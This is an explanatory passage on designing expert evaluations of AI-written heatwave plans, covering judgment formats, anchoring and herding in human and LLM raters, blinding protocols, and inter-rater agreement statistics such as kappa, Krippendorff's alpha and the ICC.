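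A win rate also combines different strengths into one number. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, but the researchers could see this only because they had collected the graders' reasons.

### The odd one out of three

Evaluators sometimes need to know whether two pieces of work contain the same ideas, as Nam and colleagues did with comments by teachers and language models on mathematics lessons and student essays. They thought experts would find it hard to rate the similarity of every pair on a fixed scale, and that the ratings would be noisy. So they showed experts three comments on the same lesson or essay and asked which was the most different.

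The experts had to judge by a stated criterion, which for the essays was what the comment asked the student to change, regardless of tone or length. Seventeen experienced educators completed 1,098 of these tasks. The researchers recorded how often each comment was chosen as the odd one out, which preserved any disagreement among the experts about a triplet. The experts also rated how difficult each choice was, and on average they found 11% of the mathematics triplets and 16% of the essay triplets difficult.

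Picking the odd one out of three plans doesn't measure quality, because the odd one could be the only good plan or the only bad one. But the city could use this form to check whether its ten AI-written plans differ in substance. Planners would see two plans from one system and one from the other. If they pick the odd one more or less at random, the two systems are probably producing much the same strategy in different words.

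### A list of yes-or-no criteria

With a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, the rater makes many small judgments instead of one overall judgment. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as surveying a city's roofs for solar panels. Each task has about 71 criteria on average. A criterion gives the expected value and how far off an answer may be, so a grader can check the answer without redoing the task.

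Three experts independently graded one AI-written piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Singh and colleagues used GDPval's formula to measure the experts' agreement on each criterion and got 99.8%, compared with 71% among GDPval's experts.

The MKA and GDPval experts had different tasks, so the difference in agreement doesn't show that the MKA experts were better judges. They decided whether a particular number or label was present and correct, while the GDPval experts decided which whole piece of work was better. Singh and colleagues themselves say that objective, factual checks should produce near-unanimity. They also limited the study to criteria with high weights and dropped some redundant ones that the work had passed, so their agreement figure may not hold for the full rubrics.

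The person who wrote the rubric made the hard judgments, such as deciding that a certain figure matters, how much error to allow, and whether it should count for 4 points or 2. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, assembling the files, solving it and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed the result. Agreement among the three graders can't show whether the rubric writer's decisions were good, because all three used the same rubric.

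The same thing would happen with the heat plans. Planners will probably disagree about whether a plan does enough for old people who live alone, but they will almost always agree on whether it schedules a daily phone call to every registered resident over 75 who lives alone. However, whoever wrote that criterion has decided that a phone call is enough and that 75 is the right age, so a plan that sends people to knock on doors instead gets no credit for it.

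*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much rubrics would differ if several experts wrote them. Its benchmark has 615 questions from business-school cases, with rubrics that language models derived from the instructors' solutions. To check the rubrics, three people with experience of grading such cases each wrote their own and used it to grade an AI's answer.

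Three people independently wrote rubrics for ten answers and scored them, working from the same case, question and instructor's solution. Their rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. When two people scored the same answer, their scores were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time. On one case, the scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

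Ten answers is a very small sample, and some of the gaps may come from how people applied their criteria rather than from the criteria themselves. Still, these graders had a model solution to work from, which the city's planners won't have. When the graders compared their own rubrics with the automated ones, they judged 96% of the pairs as either closely aligned or different but valid. Experts can apparently accept quite different rubrics as reasonable, so a score from any one rubric partly reflects who wrote it.

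The rubric's author also decides how to combine the verdicts on each criterion. In the business benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on the average question, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Both figures come from the same verdicts. The average makes more sense if the criteria are desirable extras, and the stricter figure makes more sense if missing any one would make the answer useless.

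Rubrics can miss errors as well as whole topics. Patel and colleagues note that their grading generally doesn't check for false or unsupported claims outside the rubric's criteria. A heatwave plan could meet every criterion and still send elderly volunteers out to deliver leaflets in the midday heat.

GDPval may offer an example, because its tasks also have published rubrics. Singh and colleagues used these to grade Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 88.1% with a tool for viewing images and 88.2% without it, and they conclude that the tasks don't require vision. But when experts compared whole documents, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by five points when Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its work more carefully, including by looking at the rendered pages. Perhaps the rubrics give little credit for appearance, while a professional who reads the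 whole document notices it at once.

### A rule for choosing

The form of the judgment should depend on the decision it will inform. If the city has to choose between two systems, planners should compare the systems' plans. If it has to decide whether a plan is good enough to use, it needs a score on a scale whose points are described. If it wants to send a plan back for improvement, it needs a separate score for each criterion, with reasons. To find out how varied the plans are, it can use the odd-one-out task.

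Any of these can include yes-or-no criteria, but only for matters the experts have already settled. To find out which matters are settled, two or three planners can write criteria separately, before anyone has seen a plan. If a criterion appears on every list in much the same form, it can become a yes-or-no question. The panel should score the others as dimensions, because criteria that appear on only one list or in conflicting versions still need discussion or judgment.

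The city has to decide which system to use and whether to adopt the plan, so it should combine forms of judgment. It could start with a short list of essentials, such as drinking water at every cooling centre, and send back any plan that lacks one. Planners could then compare the remaining plans in pairs, one from each system. Finally, they could score the plans that do best on a scale of 1 to 5, where a 3 might mean that they would adopt the plan after a day's corrections.

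## Keeping judgments independent: anchors, order and persuasive detail

Averaging several planners' scores reduces noise only if the planners judge independently. Suppose five planners would privately give a plan 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which averages to the 3 it deserves, but they then learn that somebody else gave it a 5 and each moves 40% of the way towards 5. Their scores become 3.2, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8 and 4.4. The average is now 3.8, and adding more planners who have also seen the 5 won't bring it down. The scores are also closer together, so the panel seems to agree more even though it has become less accurate.

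### How an anchor works

*Anchoring* occurs when a number or verdict that people have already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%.

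Researchers often express the size of the pull as an anchoring index:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{average estimate after high anchor} - \text{average estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0% means that people ignored the anchor, and 100% means that their estimates moved as far as the anchor did. The index for the wheel of fortune is 20/55, or about 36%.

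Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reviews the four main explanations psychologists have proposed for anchoring. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, although this doesn't explain why a plausible anchor, which needs no adjusting, has an effect. The number may simply be fresh in their minds, but then a figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate should affect guesses about its width as much as guesses about its height, and it affects the guesses about width less. People may also assume that whoever mentioned the number had a reason to. That assumption is often sensible, but it can't explain the effect of a number from a wheel of fortune.

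Englich favours *selective accessibility* as the explanation for anchoring. To compare a case with the anchor, people consider whether the anchor could be right, and this brings supporting evidence to mind. They then base their own estimate on whatever comes to mind most easily. A planner who hears that a colleague gave a plan a 2 would start noticing real weaknesses in it. This would explain why warning people about anchors did not help in the experiments Englich cites.

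### Estate agents and judges

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information pack, except for the asking price, which differed between groups. When the asking price was $18,000 higher, the agents' average appraisal was about $7,400 higher, or 41% of the difference. This percentage, called the anchoring index, was 48% for the students. Students tended to admit that the asking price had influenced them, while agents tended to deny it.

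Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, found a similar effect among 170 Polish property professionals. The professionals valued a flat from a description that ended with a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. Their valuations averaged 195,882 złoty with the lower price and 267,508 with the higher one, so the gap between the averages was 46% of the gap between the proposed prices (the anchoring index). Professionals with more experience were no more accurate.

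An asking price can contain real information, though, since the seller may know something about the flat that the description leaves out. The Polish description didn't give the location, so the professionals had little information besides the asking price. Appraisers were harder to sway in the experiment reported in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates* (Diaz, 1997). Those who saw an anonymous expert's earlier valuation of a piece of industrial land gave estimates that differed from the others' in the direction that anchoring predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

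A number can influence expert judgment even when the experts are told it carries no information. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, reports experiments that show this. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. Those who saw nine months gave higher sentences.

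In another experiment, junior lawyers rolled dice to set the sentencing demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. The average sentence was about five months after a three and about eight months after a nine, yet 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision. In a related rape case, a computer science student played the prosecutor. According to Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months instead of 12.

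Experience didn't reduce the anchoring effect in these studies, but experienced judges were more confident in their sentences. So the city can't find out which planners are immune to anchors by asking them.

The wider evidence mostly supports anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for extensive publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when people came across a number without comparing anything to it. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, notes that later experiments on what people would pay or accept for goods found weaker and less consistent effects than the early ones.

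### Trials in scientific peer review

Peer review is closer to the city's task, because reviewers read a long document and score it on several criteria. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers stick to their own first scores. They wrote a fake paper about flagging untrustworthy products online and recruited 108 researchers, mostly PhD students, to review it.

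Half of the reviewers saw an animated graph in which product ratings rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a 5-point scale. The other half saw a frozen first frame that stopped at 2.23. After they had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and let them revise. Because the experimenter blamed the software, the reviewers had no reason to punish the paper's authors for the weak graph.

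The reviewers who first saw the frozen graph gave the paper 5.52 out of 10 on average, then raised this to 5.91 after seeing the animation. Those who saw the animation from the start gave it 6.04, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. For the quality of the evidence, the score the graph affected most, the revised scores were slightly higher than the other group's.

This is weak evidence that anchoring is absent. The frozen graph lowered the overall score by only half a point, so the anchor was weak. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they expected, so it could easily have missed one that size. The 13 unconfident reviewers who revised their scores also ended half a point below the 13 unconfident reviewers in the other group. That could be chance, but it is worth testing with more people.

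Appraisers stuck to their own earlier judgments in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis* (1998). Experts from Atlanta valued a hypothetical apartment project in Phoenix, and eight months later they updated the valuation for changed conditions. They adjusted it too little, compared with the valuations of Atlanta experts who were valuing the project for the first time.

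Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, looked for *herding*, in which people follow the first speaker instead of using their own information. They ran the trial on 1,544 borderline papers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for about half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer for the rest. Not everybody complied, but the openers' original scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

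The conference accepted 21% of the papers where a positive reviewer spoke first and 25% of those where a negative reviewer did. Herding would produce the opposite pattern, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' scores moved towards their original average whoever spoke first.

The ICML trial shows that it doesn't matter much who opens a discussion once everybody has written a review, but reviewers can still influence each other's scores. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had medical school faculty score research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to anonymous "other reviewers". The faculty changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24%.

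Some of that updating was reasonable, since a colleague's score is normally evidence. But the asymmetry would hurt unusual proposals that some reviewers love and others hate. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports the same pattern. It also reports that low scores made evaluators look harder for weaknesses, which is a likely reason for the pattern and close to what selective accessibility predicts.

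These results differ partly because Liu and colleagues' reviewers got a better graph, which was a good reason to change their scores, while the lawyers with the dice got a number and no new facts. Uncertainty probably matters too, because a professional who has little basis for an exact figure has less evidence to weigh against the anchor. The planners will often be in that position when choosing between a 3 and a 4. People who have to write down a score first can still change it later, as the medical faculty did, but the organisers will have a record of the first score, which nobody else has influenced.

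### When the AI's verdict comes first

Planners may accept a language model's mistakes if the city saves time by having the model grade each plan and asking them to check the grade. Radiologists already work in a similar way, and some of them accept the machine's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for such findings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

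| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI system was fake, and real ones may make different or fewer mistakes. The table also doesn't show how often the radiologists would have been right with no suggestion. A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers judge the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Their result is encouraging, but each group made only 30 such readings per condition.

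Experience seems to protect radiologists better than it protected judges, perhaps because radiologists can check a suggestion against the image. A planner can check whether a plan includes a telephone list, but can't check in the same way whether the plan deserves a score of 4.

An AI's comments can also help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed some categories because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. They changed others only because they trusted the AI more than themselves. This is a reason for the city to separate the AI's specific observations from its grade, and to show the planner neither until after the planner has scored the plan.

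### Language models that see earlier scores

LLM judges can have the same problem when software keeps old scores in the prompt, for example as a plan is redrafted. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, including summaries and code reviews. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

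One version of the prompt gave no history, a second called the text a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew the prior score at random from values below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. Each model scored each text hundreds of times, producing 185,271 valid scores.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full history than with none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. As a result, Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. These are older models, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones.

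It isn't clear that this is the same as human anchoring. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score. Prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. Perhaps the model was responding to the information that an earlier version had failed rather than to the number itself. A test with high prior scores would help settle this, but all the prior scores in the study were below the threshold.

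Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. On one summary, the history lowered the model's score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 when the model had to analyse the text step by step. The warning worked better when the task was to classify commercial messages that people had already labelled. A wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. Since the warning worked on only one of the two tasks, deleting the old scores is safer, and it is easy to do.

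### Convincing detail

Raters can also be swayed by the document itself, especially if it is a scenario, a story about how the future might go. Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, but it can't make it more probable. For any two events,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

because every future in which both happen is also one in which B happens. People who judge the combination more probable than one of its parts are showing the *conjunction effect*.

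In a paper published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether added detail made a scenario seem more likely to professional forecasters. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, over three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension together.

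No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The lower estimate may also have been the mistaken one. Forecasters who saw only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and the longer version gave its readers a plausible way for the suspension to happen. Still, the two estimates can't both be right, and a panel that scores one scenario at a time may likewise rate a vivid scenario above a vaguer one that includes it.

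A scenario's probability falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose a scenario about a blackout during a heatwave has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. Each step looks likely, but the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A language model can easily add a sixth step.

Plans often need detail, such as who unlocks the cooling centre. But a plan that works only if six things go right can be no more likely to work than the least likely of them, so a planner should prefer one with a backup. The organisers should therefore ask separately how useful the detail is and how likely the whole sequence is to work.

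Asking about frequencies may help with the second question. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many men had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. When asked for percentages, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group, but only 25% did when asked for a number out of 100 men. Planners could estimate in how many of 100 similar heatwaves the blackout would happen, and in how many it would happen the way the scenario describes.

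### A protocol for the heatwave panel

Each planner should score every plan privately, and the form should lock the scores before anyone sees a colleague's. The organisers can then hold a discussion and collect a second set of scores, but they should keep both sets. This adds a round of scoring, and a planner who misreads a page can't get a quick correction from a colleague. Organisers can answer factual questions in writing and send everyone the same answer.

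Each planner should read the plans in a different order, because the first plan can become the standard for the rest and planners get tired. With few planners, random orders can still put one plan near the front too often. A simple fix is to give one planner a random order and another planner its reverse, so that every plan has the same average position. The organisers then have to keep track of several reading lists. Randomising also doesn't remove order effects from any one planner's scores, so it helps a panel's average more than it helps a city with one planner.

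Staff should put all the plans into one template with the same fonts, headings and page limit. This makes it harder for a plan to win points through polished layout or length. Reformatting takes staff time, and it hides a difference between the systems if one writes clearer documents, so the city could have a few people score the original layouts separately. Whoever does the formatting shouldn't fix mistakes, and somebody else should check that no content has gone missing.

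The template should also leave out the name of the system, and planners shouldn't learn whether any of the plans came from a human consultant. Names can affect models as well. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study in which agreement fell from 95% to 15% when identical text was attributed to different sources. With the names hidden, a planner who knows that one system tends to invent phone numbers can't tell which plans need that check, so the organisers should have somebody check such facts in every plan.

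Planners shouldn't see an AI grade before their own scores are final, and an LLM judge shouldn't see the planners' scores or its own earlier scores. This slows the city down somewhat, and planners may miss errors a model would have caught. Once the first scores are locked, the organisers can show planners a list of possible errors, without a grade, and ask whether they want to change anything.

Finally, the organisers should check whether the blinding worked. After all the scoring, each planner guesses which system wrote each plan, says how sure they are and gives a reason. This takes a few minutes. It should wait until the end because asking earlier would encourage planners to try to identify the systems while they score. Reviewers in a study of physics proposals often guessed who had written them, so the city shouldn't assume that a template is enough to hide which system wrote a plan.

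If two systems wrote equal numbers of plans, planners who guessed at random which system wrote each one would be right about half the time. If 60 of 80 guesses are correct (illustrative numbers), the planners probably recognised something. The organisers can then take the plans from one system and check whether planners who guessed correctly scored them differently from those who guessed wrong. A difference wouldn't prove prejudice, because some planners may have guessed their favourite system because they liked the plan. The reasons planners give for their guesses can help explain the difference. "It used the same odd headings throughout" suggests that the template needs work, whereas a planner who says "it was the better plan" is guessing from the score.

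## Measuring how far the experts agree

Once the first scores are locked, the organisers can check how closely the planners agree. Statisticians use many coefficients for this, and the same scores can show strong agreement on one and almost none on another.

### From percentage agreement to kappa

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure. If two planners each pass or fail 100 plans and reach the same verdict on 85 of them, their agreement is 85%. But two planners who passed nearly every plan without reading it would also agree most of the time.

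Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance agreement. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with $p_e$, the agreement expected if each planner kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random.

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is how far the planners' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

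Suppose planners A and B judge two sets of 100 plans (illustrative numbers):

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 85% | 78.1% | 0.31 |
| Second set | 45 | 40 | 8 | 7 | 85% | 50.1% | 0.70 |

In the first set, A passes 88 plans and B passes 87. If they passed plans at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.88 × 0.87 of the plans, or 76.56%, and both fail 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.56%, so chance agreement is 78.12%. Their real agreement is 6.9 points above that, out of a possible 21.9, so kappa is 0.31. In the second set, they pass 53 and 52 plans, so chance agreement is about 50%. Their real agreement is 34.9 points above that, out of a possible 49.9, so kappa is 0.70.

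The planners disagree on 15 plans in each set, but in the first set they agree much less on which plans are bad. At least one planner fails 20 plans in that set, and both fail only 5 of those. In the second set, at least one fails 55 plans, and both fail 40 of those.

Real data can also give a low kappa despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, use a study in which two veterinary eye specialists judged whether the left eye of each of 60 dogs ruled out breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because both specialists ruled out breeding for just one eye. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common. The specialists still agreed on 53 eyes, but kappa rose to 0.77.

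### The dispute over low kappas

Critics consider the way kappa corrects for chance agreement a flaw. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two raters may pass most cases because they correctly see that most deserve it, yet kappa treats much of that agreement as luck. The statistician Kilem Gwet also objects to this correction. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) explains that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if the rater had made it at random, which real raters don't do.

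Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, defend kappa by arguing that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the things being rated are very alike. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products, likewise calls its kappa of 0.29 more honest than the raw percentage. Agreement across providers was 95.1%, but 93.0% was expected by chance.

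Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses a different chance term. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average pass rate. AC1 is 0.81 for the first set of heat plans and 0.70 for the second, so it is higher for the set in which the planners could hardly agree on a bad plan. Another alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is $2p_o - 1$. It is 0.70 for both sets and gives the city no information beyond the 85% agreement rate.

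Kappa's low value for the first set therefore seems more like a useful warning than a flaw, at least if the city wants planners to catch bad plans. If the city only wants to know how often a second planner would overturn the first one's verdict, it needs only the disagreement rate, which is 15% in both sets. Comparing kappas from sets with very different pass rates is not a valid way to compare the planners' skill.

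Kappa also becomes useless when the scores barely vary. If one rater gives everything the same score and the other doesn't, kappa is exactly 0, however often they agree. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. The second zero can't come from the formula, because with perfect agreement kappa is either 1 or, if all the scores are identical, undefined (0 divided by 0). Presumably the software printed a zero in place of the undefined value.

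### Giving credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, whether two raters give 3 and 4 or 1 and 5. Weighted kappa, which applies to two raters and ordered scores, counts small gaps less than large ones. With linear weights, a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and with quadratic weights it counts sixteen times as much. On one dimension of the geospatial evaluation, the raters never differed by more than one level, and their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912.

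Weighting doesn't fix the problem with lopsided scores, though. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, copes with missing scores, and suits categories, ranks or numerical scores. It starts from disagreement:

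$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same plan, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set. If planners' scores for the same plan differ as much as scores picked at random, alpha is 0. Alpha also falls when nearly all the scores are the same, because $D_e$ is then tiny and a few disagreements are enough to make $D_o$ as large.

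### The forms of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, which was so low for the three psychiatrists, is for numerical scores from two or more raters. All its forms give the plans' share of the variation in scores, but they differ in how much of the raters' noise they count. Using the kinds of noise introduced earlier, the fullest version is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{level}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/k}$$

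Here $\sigma^2$ is a variance, "level" stands for level noise, and "rest" stands for pattern and occasion noise combined, which cannot be separated if each planner reads each plan only once.

An *agreement* ICC includes level noise, which a *consistency* ICC leaves out. A generous planner and a strict one therefore lower the agreement ICC even if they rank the plans identically. The city needs the agreement form if it will adopt every plan that scores at least 3, because a planner's leniency could determine whether a plan passes. If it only wants to rank the plans, and every planner has read every plan, the consistency form is enough. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC clearly above the agreement ICC shows that the raters differ systematically.

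The other choice is $k$. The ICC describes a single planner's scores when $k = 1$ and the panel's average when $k$ is the size of the panel. The average is more reliable because some of the noise cancels. The two ICCs can differ widely. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The single-rater agreement ICC was 0.31, and the consistency ICC for the average was 0.99. Both are correct, but the 0.99 is almost no help in judging whether two of those people would agree.

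Papers often use a notation based on *Intraclass correlations* (1979), which set out six forms of the ICC. ICC(2,1) measures the agreement of single raters, and ICC(3,k) measures the consistency of an average over k raters. The 3 also means that the raters are "fixed", or the only raters of interest. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that this is seldom if ever true, because other raters could nearly always have done the job. They also warn that leniency affects rankings when raters read different plans, since one plan may happen to get the more lenient raters.

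Suppose one planner gives four plans 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous colleague gives the same plans 2, 3, 4 and 5. These eight illustrative scores show how much the choice matters:

| Coefficient | Data it suits | Does leniency lower it? | Whose scores it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories | Yes | Single raters | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | Yes | Single raters | −0.23 |
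| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | Ordered scores, two raters | Yes | Single raters | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Almost any, with gaps | Yes | Single raters | 0.71 |
| ICC, agreement | Numerical scores | Yes | Single raters | 0.77 |
| ICC, agreement | Numerical scores | Yes, but less | The average of two | 0.87 |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores | No | Single raters or the average | 1.00 |

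With linear weights, weighted kappa would be 0.33 instead of 0.71.

### One set of ratings, several verdicts

The coefficients can differ nearly as much on real ratings. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used German students' written answers to economics and medical questions. For the economics answers, two to four trained student assistants judged such things as whether the student had made a serious attempt, whether the answer reached a clear conclusion, and how coherent it was on a scale from 0 to 3. Three of the results were:

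| Criterion and question | Unanimous | Krippendorff's alpha | Cronbach's alpha | ICC(3,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt, pilots' strike | 93.1% | 0.147 | 0.350 | 0.935 |
| Coherence, nudging people to save energy | 16.5% | 0.302 | 0.754 | 0.849 |
| Clear conclusion, nudging people to save energy | 29.4% | 0.035 | 0.495 | 0.586 |

Across the economics questions, only 5 of the 31 Krippendorff's alphas were even tentatively acceptable by the standard Baumartz and colleagues use. Yet they describe the economics ICCs as mostly good to excellent. They publish all four measures, so readers can see the conflict, but someone who wanted to defend or attack the rubric could have reported only the measure that suited them.

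The two statistics differ partly because Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between single raters and is lowered by differences in leniency, while ICC(3,k) measures the consistency of the raters' average and is unaffected by those differences. For the coherence scores, Cronbach's alpha, which also measures the consistency of an average, was 0.754 for three raters, equivalent to about 0.51 for one. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.302. Differences in leniency probably account for much of the remaining gap, since one rater's scores often had a different distribution from the others'.

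Cronbach's alpha and ICC(3,k) should be equal on the same complete data, but for the pilots' strike question they are 0.350 and 0.935. The most likely reason is that the two calculations included different answers. The published percentages and counts imply that the raters scored 72 answers, although the question had 81. If the ICC calculation included the other nine as unanimous failures, perhaps because they were blank, the ICC would be about 0.93, almost exactly as published. In that case, most of the apparent reliability comes from nine answers that could be failed without expert judgment.

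### Labels such as "substantial agreement"

Many papers translate a coefficient into a word. Landis and Koch published the most popular scale in 1977. On it, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this scale. By the same scale, the planners' agreement is "fair" for the first set of heat plans and "substantial" for the second, even though they disagreed on the same number of plans in each set.

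The label for a given ICC also depends on the scale used. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call an ICC between 0.5 and 0.75 moderate. *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students* calls 0.559 fair and 0.755 excellent, though 0.755 only just counts as good on Koo and Li's scale.

Changing the coefficient can alter measured agreement even more. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct, and they agreed 92.6% of the time. The paper calls this substantial agreement, based on a PABAK of 0.853. It also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.067 for the same judgments and attributes the low value to the lopsided data.

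In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) complain that thresholds often rest on arbitrary rules of thumb, and try instead to work out how much rating error a given level of agreement implies. The city could do something similar by asking how often its decision would change if a different planner had done the scoring. An ICC of 0.6 may be high enough for choosing ten plans to examine more closely, but much too low for rejecting a plan based on one planner's score.

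### Why agreement can be high or low for the wrong reasons

Experts agree more easily on narrow criteria, as those who used yes-or-no rubrics did. In a study by Baumartz and colleagues, doctoral students in medicine rated answers about breathing problems on Mount Everest. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.968 for one yes-or-no item about treatment and 0.437 for the coherence of the same answers. But another yes-or-no item about treatment reached only 0.077, so the format doesn't guarantee agreement.

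Shared training can also raise agreement without improving judgment. If a workshop teaches planners to give a 4 to any plan with a map of cooling centres, their scores will match closely. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that high agreement can come from oversimplified guidelines, and that experts with similar backgrounds may share biases. One check is to have a few planners from another city score some of the plans using only the written rubric. If their scores differ from the panel's, the panel may have learned a convention that the rubric doesn't contain. The outsiders may also lack local knowledge, so it helps to ask for their reasons.

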